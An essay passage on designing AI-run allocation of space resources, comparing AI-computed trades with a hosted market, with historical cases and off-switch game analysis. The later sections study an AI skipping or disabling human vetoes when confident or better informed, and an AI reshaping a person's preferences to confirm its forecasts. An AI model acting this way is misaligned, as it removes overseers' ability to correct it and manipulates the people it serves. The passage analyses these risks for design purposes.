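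Enoch's main examples are two patients who need a blood transfusion, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids it and a man who is terrified of needles. Both are unconscious, and both would refuse if they were awake. Enoch thinks that doctors may give blood to the second patient, and that giving it to the first is at least more troubling. The Christian Scientist's refusal expresses a commitment she identifies with, while the other patient would probably like to be rid of his fear. This also answers the objection that only the underlying reasons matter. The doctor doesn't believe in Christian Science, and a different religion would have made the same difference. The doctor respects the fact that the patient would have refused because of a commitment central to who she is.

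Enoch's argument gives computed trade less support than it first appears to. He wants to set aside superficial wishes and keep deep commitments, including mistaken ones. He stipulates that the Christian Scientist would give up her religion if she were fully rational, and he still thinks that her refusal counts. An idealization procedure that gives people all the facts and centuries to think might remove many such commitments. An AI acting on the result would then do something close to what troubles Enoch in the first patient's case. To use his argument, the designers would need a more limited procedure that corrects a person's beliefs about stars and prices without changing her faith.

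Even the gentler procedure would have trouble when a person's commitments conflict with what he would consent to. Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as devout as the first but would give in and ask for the blood if he were awake. Following his commitments means withholding the transfusion, and following his hypothetical consent means giving it. Enoch admits that he doesn't know which is right when this patient is unconscious. An AI would face the same puzzle with a believer who would sell a holy site if the price were high enough.

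Computed trade has more trouble meeting the concern for sovereignty. If Enoch asks his daughter to pass the salt and she refuses for the sake of his health, she overrides a decision that belongs to him, though her refusal threatens no deep commitment of his. This is so even if a wiser Enoch would have wanted less salt. He thinks people care a great deal about this kind of authority in politics. A dictatorship that governed according to everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he concludes that hypothetical consent can't make political authority legitimate.

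Acting on what someone would say is most defensible when nobody can ask him. Ben, unlike the patients, is awake, so the AI can ask whether he accepts the trade before it takes effect. If it doesn't ask because he might refuse, it is overriding him, however well it understands his commitments. Defenders of computed trade can answer that Ben's decision also affects other people, including a later Ben who can't yet speak for himself. That is a reason to limit what Ben may decide, but it doesn't show that he has agreed to anything.

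### Preferences that the market or the AI creates

So far Ben has changed his mind for reasons unrelated to trade. But people's values can also change because someone else wants them to change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have discussed at length how to choose rationally when one's values may change, but have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy.

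Ana has good reason to influence Ben's tastes. Before they trade, she gains if he wants near resources less. If she persuaded him to lower his exponent on them from 0.3 to 0.1, he would give up more of them, and her utility after the trade would be 0.647 instead of 0.574. Once she owns most of the near resources, she gains if he wants them more. If she then persuades him to share her tastes and the market reopens, she ends up with about 75% of everything, even though they started with an equal split and Ben made both trades willingly at market prices.

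A computed trade, if it really is final, blocks the second half of this scheme but not the first, because people who know the launch is coming can try to change one another's tastes beforehand. A good idealization procedure would try to undo such influence by working out what Ben would want if Ana had left him alone. In a hosted exchange, the AI could restrict advertising and persuasion, but it would have to distinguish a campaign to manipulate Ben from an honest description of how pleasant the land is.

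People's preferences can change without anyone intending it. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel re-examine the standard theorems about competitive markets, assuming that people's preferences depend on the economy they live in and that people know this. They leave the rest of the standard model unchanged so that no other market failure can explain the results. If an exchange underfunds animal sanctuaries because of free riding, for example, people who care about animals will be disappointed year after year. Some of them may learn to care less, and funding will then fall further. A later survey would show that the exchange was giving people roughly what they wanted.

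Sometimes every option changes a person in a way that makes her regret it. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) describes someone who is deciding whether to marry and knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist concludes, among other things, that what she ought to do for her own sake doesn't depend on how she would have felt about a life she never led. Suppose Ben is like this. If he gets mostly galaxies, he will come to care about land as Ana does, and his bundle will be worth 0.336 to him. If he gets Ana's bundle, he will care about galaxies as he did at first, and it will be worth 0.317. If the market reopened, he would trade for the other bundle and regret that too. Keeping half of each good would give him 0.500 whichever way his tastes went, so an adviser who could foresee this should tell him not to trade.

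An AI that computes the trade can also make its own forecasts come true. Suppose it mistakes Ana's tastes for Ben's and assigns her the galaxies, a bundle worth 0.336 to her. She spends decades far from Earth, talking every day to an AI that finds distant places wonderful, and comes to agree. Her bundle is now worth 0.568 to her, and she reports that the AI knew her better than she knew herself. Her later testimony would be the same if the forecast had been right from the start.

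Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what a person can get "adaptive preferences". *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) discusses them using the same two kinds of autonomy. It starts from the view that consent is extremely important and often suspicious. Ana's contentment is suspicious because the AI helped to produce it, but dismissing it would also be suspicious, since that would mean telling her that her happiness doesn't count.

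The designers could record everyone's preferences before launch and judge the AI only by those records. The AI then couldn't score better by changing what people want, but it would be marked wrong whenever it acted on something people had learned since launch. The designers could instead forbid the AI to influence what people want, but an AI that answers questions will do so anyway. Even telling Ana that her favourite star is about to explode changes what she wants. A workable rule might allow the AI to tell people things that are true and relevant to their choices, but forbid it to choose among them by how they would change the listener's preferences. To enforce this rule, someone would have to compare what the AI told Ana with what it could have told her, across decades of conversation.

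## Early sales that cannot be undone

An adviser can show Ben what he would lose by selling if his tastes change, but he may sign anyway, and he can lose everything he got from the equal split in a single contract. Today, someone who sells a house too cheaply can usually go back to work and save for another. If AI does nearly all the work, someone who has sold her share of the stars will have little left that anyone wants to buy, including her labor.

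Forethought describes several ways people might come to regret such a sale. A seller may think she has no use for more than she already owns, and later discover projects that would have needed all of it. She may be impatient, confused or under pressure. Wealthy and well-connected people may also understand what the claims are worth before anyone else does. In these cases the seller regrets her reasoning, whatever happened afterwards, whereas someone who loses a fair bet may have reasoned well.

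*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about *AI 2040* by someone who wrote parts of it, describes how people might live once AIs can take most white-collar jobs. Voters respond with a citizen's dividend pegged to computing power, which rises from $25,000 per person a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Nobody would need to sell a galaxy to buy food. But a seller could hardly use the dividend to catch up with the buyer, who receives the same amount. She would have to spend less than he does for a very long time.

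### The tradable shares in *AI 2040*

In the plan's epilogue, claims to space resources are distributed widely, and people can exchange them for assets on Earth. Some people use wealth from before advanced AI to buy other people's galaxies, which they then own permanently. The epilogue allows for a lasting underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. It also describes setting aside a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The AI Futures Project kept all this out of the main text, partly because it worried that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

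In July 2026 a critic who otherwise admired the plan objected to this part, arguing that lifespans are at stake rather than luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one galaxy, and could keep a mind running for about a thousand times as long. A bigger house soon stops adding much to a person's life, but extra years may keep adding to it. On this view, someone who trades most of her galaxies for a better life on Earth has agreed to die much sooner.

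The argument is strongest for people who want to live for as long as physics allows. Others might reasonably prefer a better first century to a longer life in the very distant future. But a person of 30 has little idea which she would prefer at 3,000, and she cannot undo the sale if her preference changes.

The critic also worried that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives have a reason to take reckless bets before launch and to fight safety measures that would delay the payoff. The plan's supplement on space governance describes a similar danger. If people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the transition competing for position. An equal split removes much of this incentive, but free resale brings some of it back, because people can use money saved before launch to buy others' shares afterward.

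How many shares it would buy depends on the price. One rough estimate from 2026 starts with world assets of about $500 trillion and about 20 billion reachable galaxies the size of the Milky Way. If people valued all the galaxies together as highly as everything they own now, each would cost $25,000. The lower end of the estimate is 1% of that, or $250. If galaxies sold for less than roughly this, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. Both figures are amounts invested in the stock market today, not cash prices on the day of the auction.

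If 20 billion galaxies are split equally among eight billion people, each person gets 2.5 galaxies, worth between $625 and $62,500 at these prices. Someone with $1 billion invested today could then buy the shares of between 16,000 and 1.6 million people. This assumes that ordinary investments keep pace with the whole economy through the arrival of advanced AI, which several commenters doubted. A price near the lower bound could also be a problem for buyers, who may lose their title at the next change of government if they paid so little that the sale looks like theft.

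Another commenter doubted that most people would sell, because even those with only a mild interest in space would care somewhat about their share of it. The commenter also argued that with so many sellers, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. The first point is plausible, but a large number of sellers would lower the price without preventing sales. If buyers spent a tenth of the world's $500 trillion, they could pay 4 billion people $12,500 each. Whether people would accept such a price depends on how badly they need money and how well they understand what they hold.

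### Vouchers, allotments and shares

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell the vouchers freely from the start. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, so many people needed cash. Before the programme ended in mid-1994, vouchers sold for roughly $4 to $20. Together, the 148 million vouchers were a claim on much of the industry of one of the world's largest oil and gas producers. At $20 each, they would have cost less than $3 billion in total.

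According to Forethought, most Russians sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and wealth became extremely concentrated among a few insiders. The critic of *AI 2040* sees the same design in its tradable claims. But sales by ordinary citizens explain only part of what happened in Russia. Many people exchanged their vouchers for shares in their own workplaces or put them into investment funds, many of which failed. Managers and workers could buy into their firms on special terms. Some of the largest fortunes came from the loans-for-shares deals that began in 1995, when the government gave favoured banks stakes in oil and metals companies. The vouchers had expired by then, so a ban on selling them would not have prevented those deals.

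People often cite the allotment of Native American land for the same lesson, but this example needs even more care because most of the lost land never reached individual owners. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided land that tribes held in common into individual plots, typically 160 acres for the head of a family. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. The government called about 60 million of the lost acres "surplus" and acquired them from the tribes or opened them to settlers. Individual owners lost about 27 million acres, roughly two thirds of all the land they had received.

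Those losses came partly from officials' decisions, not only from hasty sales. The Dawes Act put each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it. In 1906 Congress let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he considered competent. Officials used this test of competence to issue full titles to thousands of people, including some who had not asked for them. A full title made the land taxable, and owners with little cash then sold it or lost it over unpaid taxes.

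Alaska is a more hopeful case. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Native land claims by transferring 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new Native-owned corporations. About 80,000 people received shares, and the law barred them from selling those shares for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. In 1987 Congress amended the law so that the bar on sales continues unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and the regional corporations have kept the bar in place.

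The bar on sales has prevented outsiders from buying up the shares, but it also stops a shareholder who thinks the managers are incompetent from selling and investing elsewhere. The managers can still lose the money even if no one sells shares. One regional corporation, Bering Straits, filed for bankruptcy in 1986.

Both laws began with a waiting period of about a generation. The important difference was that officials who answered to other voters could end the wait under one law, while the owners themselves decide under the other. An AI that enforces a waiting period would be harder to corrupt than an Interior Department official, but this protects the owners only if nobody else can change the rule.

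### Drift without bad decisions

Shares can also become unequal without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it, but each year Ana spends 1% of what she has and Ben spends 2%. After a century Ana owns 73% of their combined wealth. After 500 years she owns more than 99%.

The mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that differences in patience would eventually divide a society into two classes. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households can't borrow against their future wages, and in the long run the most patient household owns all the capital while everyone else lives on wages. If labour is worth almost nothing, the others have only whatever dividend the government pays.

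The model leaves out things that slow this process. People save more when their incomes are uncertain, and patient parents may have impatient children who spend the inheritance. But impatient heirs matter much less if the same patient owner lives for thousands of years.

Nozick, whose minimal state gave the nightwatchmen their name, thought results like these were no cause for complaint. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to begin with whatever distribution they consider just, such as an equal one. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket. A million people come to see him play, and he ends up with $250,000. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend some of it on watching him. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust, and argues that keeping everyone equal would require constant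 interference in people's lives.

The numbers in a hosted exchange could be much larger. If a billion people each gave a favourite singer 0.1% of their share of space, she would end up with the equivalent of a million people's shares. Each fan would still have 99.9% of their share and little reason to regret the gift.

Rawls answers that many agreements that each look fair can, over a long period, erode the conditions that made them fair, such as reasonably equal bargaining power. Nobody can prevent this by judging each contract separately, because the people who sign a contract can't foresee the combined effect of everyone's contracts. Rawls therefore relies on background institutions, such as taxes on inheritance, to preserve fair conditions, and leaves people free to make their own agreements within the rules those institutions set.

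Which of them is right about space depends partly on what wealth can buy there. If the singer can buy only a longer and more pleasant life with her million shares, Nozick's argument is hard to reject. But if she can also buy better negotiators or influence over laws, she can shape the terms of everyone's next trade. A commenter on the July objection argued that beyond a certain level of inequality, people use what they have to take more from others, often legally. An incorruptible AI would stop her from breaking the rules, but not necessarily from paying for a campaign to change them.

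### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is a waiting period before anyone can sell. The supplement to *AI 2040* mentions this option but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. A wait rules out early insurance deals and is hard on people who need something now, such as an expensive treatment. It helps only if people learn more about their claims while they wait.

People might get around a limit on early sales by promising now to sell later. Forethought notes that courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce an assignment of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and an AI host could follow a similar rule. Families, churches or employers could still pressure people to keep their promises. The host would also have to look for sales disguised as loans, leases or gifts, which would mean more surveillance of ordinary life.

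Another option is to cap the fraction of their share that each person may sell. Forethought suggests 10% as an example. A 10% cap, measured by value, would have prevented Ana and Ben from completing their earlier trade, in which each sold a quarter of their holdings.

| Most that Ana may sell | Her utility after a good trade | Her utility if she gets nothing in return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.500 |
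| 10% | 0.543 | 0.450 |
| 25% | 0.574 | 0.375 |
| Everything | 0.574 | 0 |

With a 10% cap, Ana trades only 40% as much but keeps 59% of the gains from trade, because in her first exchanges she gives up things she hardly wants. This is a strong argument for a cap, but the cap has to apply over a lifetime. Someone who can sell 10% of what remains every year could have only 35% left after ten years. A cap also does nothing about the slower drift if people can still save their income and buy from others with it. Forethought mentions a limit on the total that anyone may own, which would deal with this, but it would also stop a large project that needs many galaxies unless its supporters could pool their shares.

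The designers could instead release the resources in tranches. The *AI 2040* supplement raises the option of distributing 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. Anyone who sold her whole first tranche would still be due most of her share, and would know more by the next round. The critic prefers to allocate everything within 1,000 light-years first and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. If matter filled space evenly, the second shell would contain 7 times as much as the first and the tenth 271 times as much, so the first round would distribute only a tiny fraction of the total.

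Delay itself would waste few resources. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable resources out of reach each year, so waiting a thousand years would lose about one part in five million. People could also settle galaxies before deciding who owned them, with something like Forethought's nightwatchmen guarding what remained.

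The greater danger is conflict over the later rounds. Forethought discusses a related problem with treaties that expire, such as a deal between the United States and China that covers only resources likely to be useful within 20 years. Both sides may race to strengthen their positions before they renegotiate, and the new terms will favour whichever side is stronger by then. The designers could prevent this by giving everyone an equal claim to every tranche at launch and delaying only the right to sell it. But that would commit resources they might have kept for people who don't exist yet.

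The critic would prefer to make shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. Precedents include bans on organ sales and US rules that stop people from signing away Social Security benefits and most pension rights. Selling a share of space would then be a little like selling oneself into slavery, which the law forbids even when the seller agrees. Forethought points out that people might trade political influence over the resources instead. Laws against selling votes would limit this, though people could still swap votes.

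A full ban leaves Ana and Ben with 0.500 each, but short leases could recover much of what they lose. If both kinds of resources produce something useful every year, Ana and Ben can make their earlier swap as a one-year loan. They get all the gains from trade that year, and either can stop at the end of it. This works well for land or sunlight, but not for fuel, which people use up, or for a distant galaxy that settlers need millions of years to reach.

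The critic expects nearly everyone to find some use for an inalienable share, even if they only mine it and send the output home. This seems right for nearby stars. But in much of the reachable universe, nothing could be sent back, because cosmic expansion will have carried Earth out of a probe's reach by the time it arrives. An owner who cares only about life on Earth would have no use for those galaxies, and a ban on transfers would stop her from passing them to someone who could use them.

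The last safeguard is to cancel bad deals afterwards. Courts already cancel some contracts for duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but poor judgement alone isn't usually enough. Forethought suggests much broader grounds, with AI advisers helping judges decide whether someone seriously misjudged a deal given what was knowable at the time. People could also add a clause to their contracts that voids the deal if a future AI they had agreed on finds it poorly conceived. Forethought points out that a voluntary clause wouldn't help the people most likely to make disastrous deals, and thinks the rules might have to require it for some deals.

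It matters that the test is based on the original decision and not on later regret, because a right to cancel regretted sales, though meant to protect sellers, would greatly lower the price they could get. Suppose Ben wants to buy a claim from Ana that is equally likely to turn out to be worth 200 or 20. If the sale is final, he might pay up to 110. If she can cancel whenever she regrets it, she will refund his money when the claim turns out to be worth 200 and let him keep the claim when it turns out to be worth 20, so he will offer her no more than 20.

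Forethought also considers letting only people who pass a test of understanding make early deals. The Dawes Act is a warning here, because whoever runs the test can use it to approve bad sales as well as to block them. A test also favours educated people, who might then be the only ones able to trade early. Of these safeguards, a lifetime cap seems to offer the best balance of protection and drawbacks, because it limits the damage from every kind of mistake without requiring anyone to judge a seller's wisdom.

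### People born after the split

Limits on sales don't help future people who never had a share. One writer on dividing resources after the arrival of advanced AI thinks splitting everything equally among living people would be a moral catastrophe, because it would make them oligarchs over future people and lock in their values. An equal split would also give people an incentive, before the AI is launched, to spread their ideals as widely as possible and to create as many like-minded people as they could.

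Another participant replied that present people have every reason to pursue what they want, which can include caring about others. Anyone who wants to benefit future people more than that can do so from her own share. Demanding that everyone else contribute too is a refusal to cooperate, and invites the same in return. Someone objected that a person who didn't know whether she would live early or late would not give everything to the early people. The participant declined to reason from that position because later people may have modified minds, so it isn't clear that a present person could have been one of them. And if there is a good argument for giving future people more, a superintelligent AI acting on her behalf will find it, so she need not commit herself now.

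The reply is consistent, but it makes people born later depend on gifts. Providing for them is a moral public good, so free riding may leave them with less than any of the owners would like. Even if only the wishes of present people count, there is a case for setting something aside for them before the split.

The designers could easily set up a reserve for later people, but it would be hard to make it last. Suppose they hold back half of everything and divide the rest equally among the eight billion people alive at launch. The reserve could then give the same amount to another eight billion people. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, it would run out in roughly 60 years. If people could copy themselves as software, it might run out within hours.

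Copying is the most serious problem for any rule that gives a full share to each new person, because someone could multiply her holdings by making copies who share her aims. A commenter on the *AI 2040* objection raised this, and the critic suggested treating clones as part of the same entity. The critic also thought the plan's universal rights could include a ban on forcing one's values on children. Many cases fall between these two proposals. Someone could raise a thousand children who freely come to agree with her, or make copies that differ from her just enough to count as new people.

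Under a different rule, whoever creates a person would have to provide that person's share. Someone who made ten copies of herself would then have to divide her holdings among eleven people, so nobody could gain from copying. But inequality would pass from parents to children. If Ben sold everything on the first day, his daughter would start with nothing, although she took no part in the sale. The host could refuse to let people have children they can't provide for, but then whether someone may become a parent could depend on an old property deal.

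Even when nobody can sell, equal inheritance can divide land into shares that are useless to nearly all the heirs. After allotment, many plots stayed in trust and passed to the owners' heirs in ever smaller fractions. In 1987 the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The tract brought in $1,080 a year and cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year to administer.

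The Alaska corporations had to deal with later generations too, because the original settlement gave shares only to people alive on 18 December 1971. People born later could inherit shares but didn't get any of their own. The 1987 amendments let existing shareholders vote to issue new shares, and several corporations have done so, even though each new share reduces what the other shareholders receive. This is some evidence that owners will share with newcomers, though these newcomers were mostly their own children and grandchildren. Other corporations haven't issued new shares, so newcomers can't count on getting them.

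Some of the new shares expire when the holder dies, which prevents the endless division that happened with allotted land. A hosted exchange could likewise return each share to a common pool when its owner dies. This would work well if people lived for about 80 years. *Introducing Plan A* supposes that by 2100 people will probably have cured ageing, and if so, the pool would fill very slowly. The shares would then need to expire after a fixed term, perhaps a few thousand years, but that would upset anyone whose project takes longer.

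### Computed trade has no hasty sellers

A computed trade avoids many of the problems with early sales. The AI sells Ana's galaxy only if her idealized self would have sold it, so she can't lose it because she needed cash that week or because someone with a better adviser talked her into a bad deal.

It might prevent the slow drift too, depending on how the AI treats impatience. Ramsey thought it was indefensible to care less about later enjoyments merely because they are later, and that doing so came from a weak imagination. If Ben would agree after reflection, his idealized self has no reason to spend faster than Ana's, and their shares can stay level. But if the procedure preserves his impatience, the AI will schedule his decline at launch. With the same spending rates as before, he would have less than 1% of their combined wealth after 500 years, and he couldn't change his habits halfway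 through.

Computed trade also puts everyone at risk at once. In a hosted exchange, some people sell in the first week, while others wait and can learn from how the early sales turn out. Under computed trade, nobody waits, so if the AI's model of reflection is wrong, the error may affect billions of people on the same day.

People born later are a particular problem for a calculation done once. The AI can't work out what they would want on reflection, because they don't exist yet and their wants will depend partly on the world the calculation creates. It could assign each expected newcomer an average bundle, which would give them no gains from trade. Or it could leave their share unassigned, but then somebody would have to make further decisions after launch.

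The safeguards for a hosted exchange could limit the damage here as well. When the AI mistook Ana's tastes for Ben's, her utility fell from 0.500 to 0.336. If the AI had been able to trade only 10% of her holdings, her utility would have fallen to 0.443, and she would still have had the other 90% when somebody noticed the mistake.

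## Which design allows mistakes to be corrected

A mistake gets corrected only if somebody notices it and has the power to reverse it. Which design does better at this depends on what has gone wrong.

### Four kinds of mistake

The AI may misjudge what a person wants, or its designers may have picked a bad procedure for idealizing preferences. The rules about titles, contracts or who counts as an owner may be bad. Or the AI may not do what its designers intended.

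| Mistake | Under computed trade | Under hosted exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of a person | She may notice but can't prove it. She can trade her way out if her titles are transferable. | She can refuse a bad offer. Once she has signed, she needs a willing trading partner. |
| Bad idealization procedure | It is hard to notice, and only whoever can change the AI's instructions can fix it. | It affects people whose advisers use it. They can change advisers but can't undo finished trades. |
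| Bad rules | The losers notice, but need a power to amend the rules. | The same. |
| AI not doing what was intended | Perhaps nobody notices, and nobody can reverse it once the AI is stronger than everyone else. | People can check the register against their contracts, but reversing it is just as hard. |

A wrong model of a person is the easiest mistake to repair. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the AI gives every Ana the bundle meant for Ben and vice versa. Their utilities are then 0.336 for Ana and 0.317 for Ben. But both bundles cost exactly 1 at the market prices, so if people can sell what they received, they can reach 0.574 and 0.568 by trading, the same utilities they would have had without the mistake.

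If the AI also gets the prices wrong, trade repairs less of the damage. Suppose it puts the number for all the Anas at 0.6 instead of 0.8, which makes near resources too cheap. When the market reopens, each Ana ends up with 0.604 and each Ben with 0.537. The goods have reached the people who want them, but the error has moved wealth from the Bens to the Anas, who have no reason to give it back.

A bad idealization procedure is harder to detect because a good one would also produce surprising results. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would still recoil at interracial marriage. He expects any good future to include something that would horrify people today, so their horror is weak evidence that a procedure has failed.

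Misbehavior by the AI itself is easier to detect under hosted exchange, because Ana can keep a copy of every contract and compare it with the register. Under computed trade, she has nothing similar to compare with the AI's account of what her idealized self would have accepted.

### What a veto is worth

The economic case for keeping a choice open comes from decisions about wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development that nobody can undo. Someone who preserves the land today can still develop it later. If she will know more by then, being able to decide later is worth something to her, and she loses that by developing now. Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

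Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a formula. Option value is what a person can expect if she chooses after learning the facts, minus what she can expect if she commits to whichever choice looks best on average today. Analysts often used the average and ignored the possibility of learning, and Fisher admits he did too.

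Suppose a computed trade has a 70% chance of being right, which would make it worth 10 more than keeping the equal split, and a 30% chance of being badly wrong, which would make it worth 20 less. If the AI acts at once, the expected gain over the equal split is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If people can first find out whether the trade is right and veto it if it is wrong, the expected gain is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting is therefore better if the delay reduces the expected gain by less than 6, even for people who are not averse to risk.

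People might also judge wrongly, rejecting some good trades and allowing some bad ones. If they are wrong 20% of the time, the expected value falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, and the largest acceptable loss from delay falls to 3.4.

| How often people decide wrongly | Value with a veto, before the cost of delay | Most that delay can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
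| 40% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Acting at once is better |

The veto stops being worthwhile when the error rate reaches about 46%. The error rate could be high for a trade based on idealized preferences, because Ana can tell whether she likes her bundle now but not whether she would like it after a thousand years of thought.

The harm from delay is also uncertain. The expansion of the universe puts very little out of reach in a thousand years, but people who need something now may die waiting. Goldstein and Salib object that a long pause for reflection may require a halt to growth. They calculate that an economy growing at 3% a year would be about 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that grew normally would have changed beyond recognition before it finished reflecting.

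Environmental economists call this gain "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A veto is worth less if people can reverse a mistake by trading, and worth nothing if they will know no more next year than they do now. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies the argument to uncertainty about future preferences, which is closer to Ana's problem. It finds that this uncertainty can be a powerful reason to conserve things, in some conditions equivalent to discounting future benefits less.

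Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever people decided. Ana may instead need to own part of a galaxy to learn whether she wants one. In that case, the AI could carry out a tenth of the trade as a trial. If the trial goes well, the AI completes the trade and people get the full 10. If it goes badly, the AI stops and people lose 2. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, almost as much as with a perfect veto. This works only if a tenth of the trade reveals whether the whole is a mistake, which is more likely for a person's taste in land than for the effects of reorganizing a civilization.

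### When an AI has reason to wait

So far, the AI has waited because its designers told it to. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine whose goal is to help someone would choose to wait. In their model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

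If the person judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she will allow the action if it is good for her and switch the robot off if it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, even if it is very confident. But the robot can gain by waiting only if it treats her decision as evidence about what she wants, rather than as an event unrelated to it.

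The result changes if the person makes mistakes. A robot that is certain what she wants will wait for her decision only if it expects her to judge perfectly. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the machine will not disable its off switch only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

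In the trade example, an AI that is 95% sure of its calculation expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 from acting at once. If people decide wrongly 20% of the time, it expects only 7.4 from giving them a veto, so it would rather skip the vote even if voting took no time. This is reasonable if the AI really is right 95% of the time. But if its true chance of being right is 70%, the expected value is 1 without the vote and 4.4 with it. The AI's overconfidence would both make the bad trade more likely and remove the check that might have stopped it.

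A flat error rate may overstate how often people make serious mistakes. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a single probability that the person is rational, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. Under their formula, people who wrongly reject a gain of 10 one time in five would wrongly accept a loss of 20 one time in 17. The largest loss from delay at which it is still worth waiting for the person's decision then rises from 3.4 to about 4.2.

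Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. A computed trade has an enormous number of possible allocations. They also note that in their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. An AI with scans of everyone's brains would have such a source.

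Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the machine know things that the person doesn't. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of an operating system the code works on. The user knows which version she has. Code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, while code for version 1.0 does no harm on version 2.0 but leaves the files undeleted. The payoffs are:

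| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks without telling the user which code it has, she does best to say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, because the older code can cause only a small loss at worst. So even a helpful machine working for a perfectly rational person may have good reason to act without asking her.

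Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that knows everything relevant the person knows never needs to ask her. An AI that believes it has worked out Ana's idealized preferences would likewise conclude that it doesn't need to ask her. Giving the person more information or the machine less can backfire by making the machine defer less often. Designers who want people to have a veto should therefore make the trade conditional on those people's approval, rather than expect a helpful AI to ask for it.

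### The safeguards in Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky intended his computed design, coherent extrapolated volition, as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure whose main purpose was to work out what procedure people would want in its place. The replacement might be a constitution, a legislature, another AI or nothing. He criticized other proposals for AI morality for having no way to recover if the programmers chose the wrong principles. In his design, the AI would change its rules if people objected, and would change them in advance if it could predict that people would object later.

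This safeguard depends on the AI predicting the objections, so it offers little protection if the prediction is wrong. For that case, Yudkowsky considers a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer yes or no. The programmers could also stop the project at any point before the AI was irrevocably in motion, but they would not be allowed to adjust the result to suit themselves.

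Programmers who can only reject results can still steer the outcome if they can keep rejecting them until they get one they like. Yudkowsky therefore allows about three attempts, which he calculates would give the programmers 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and warns against making sixteen.

Limiting how many trades the AI can propose also makes a veto less vulnerable to human error. If people wrongly accept a bad trade 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they accept at least one of three bad proposals is 49%. With sixteen bad proposals, it is 97%. If the AI could keep submitting revised trades until people said yes, ratification would be almost useless.

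A computed trade could have a Last Judge and an off switch, because both are used before launch. The replaceable starting procedure is harder to include, because if the AI assigns every galaxy to an owner on the first day, a better procedure adopted later can change the allocation only by taking property from people.

### How long a hosted exchange stays open

Goldstein and Salib give the best argument for correcting mistakes as they appear. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know in advance which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time, so every policy remains provisional. Goldstein and Salib expect the ability to correct mistakes to matter more in the far future, when people will be less certain about which policies work and bad ones may last longer.

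This is an argument for democracy rather than markets. A hosted exchange has the same advantage only if voters can change its rules and the AI follows the changed rules. The power to change rules also makes property titles less secure, because a majority that can abolish a bad kind of contract may be able to confiscate a galaxy. Requiring a larger majority for amendments protects owners but also makes bad rules harder to change.

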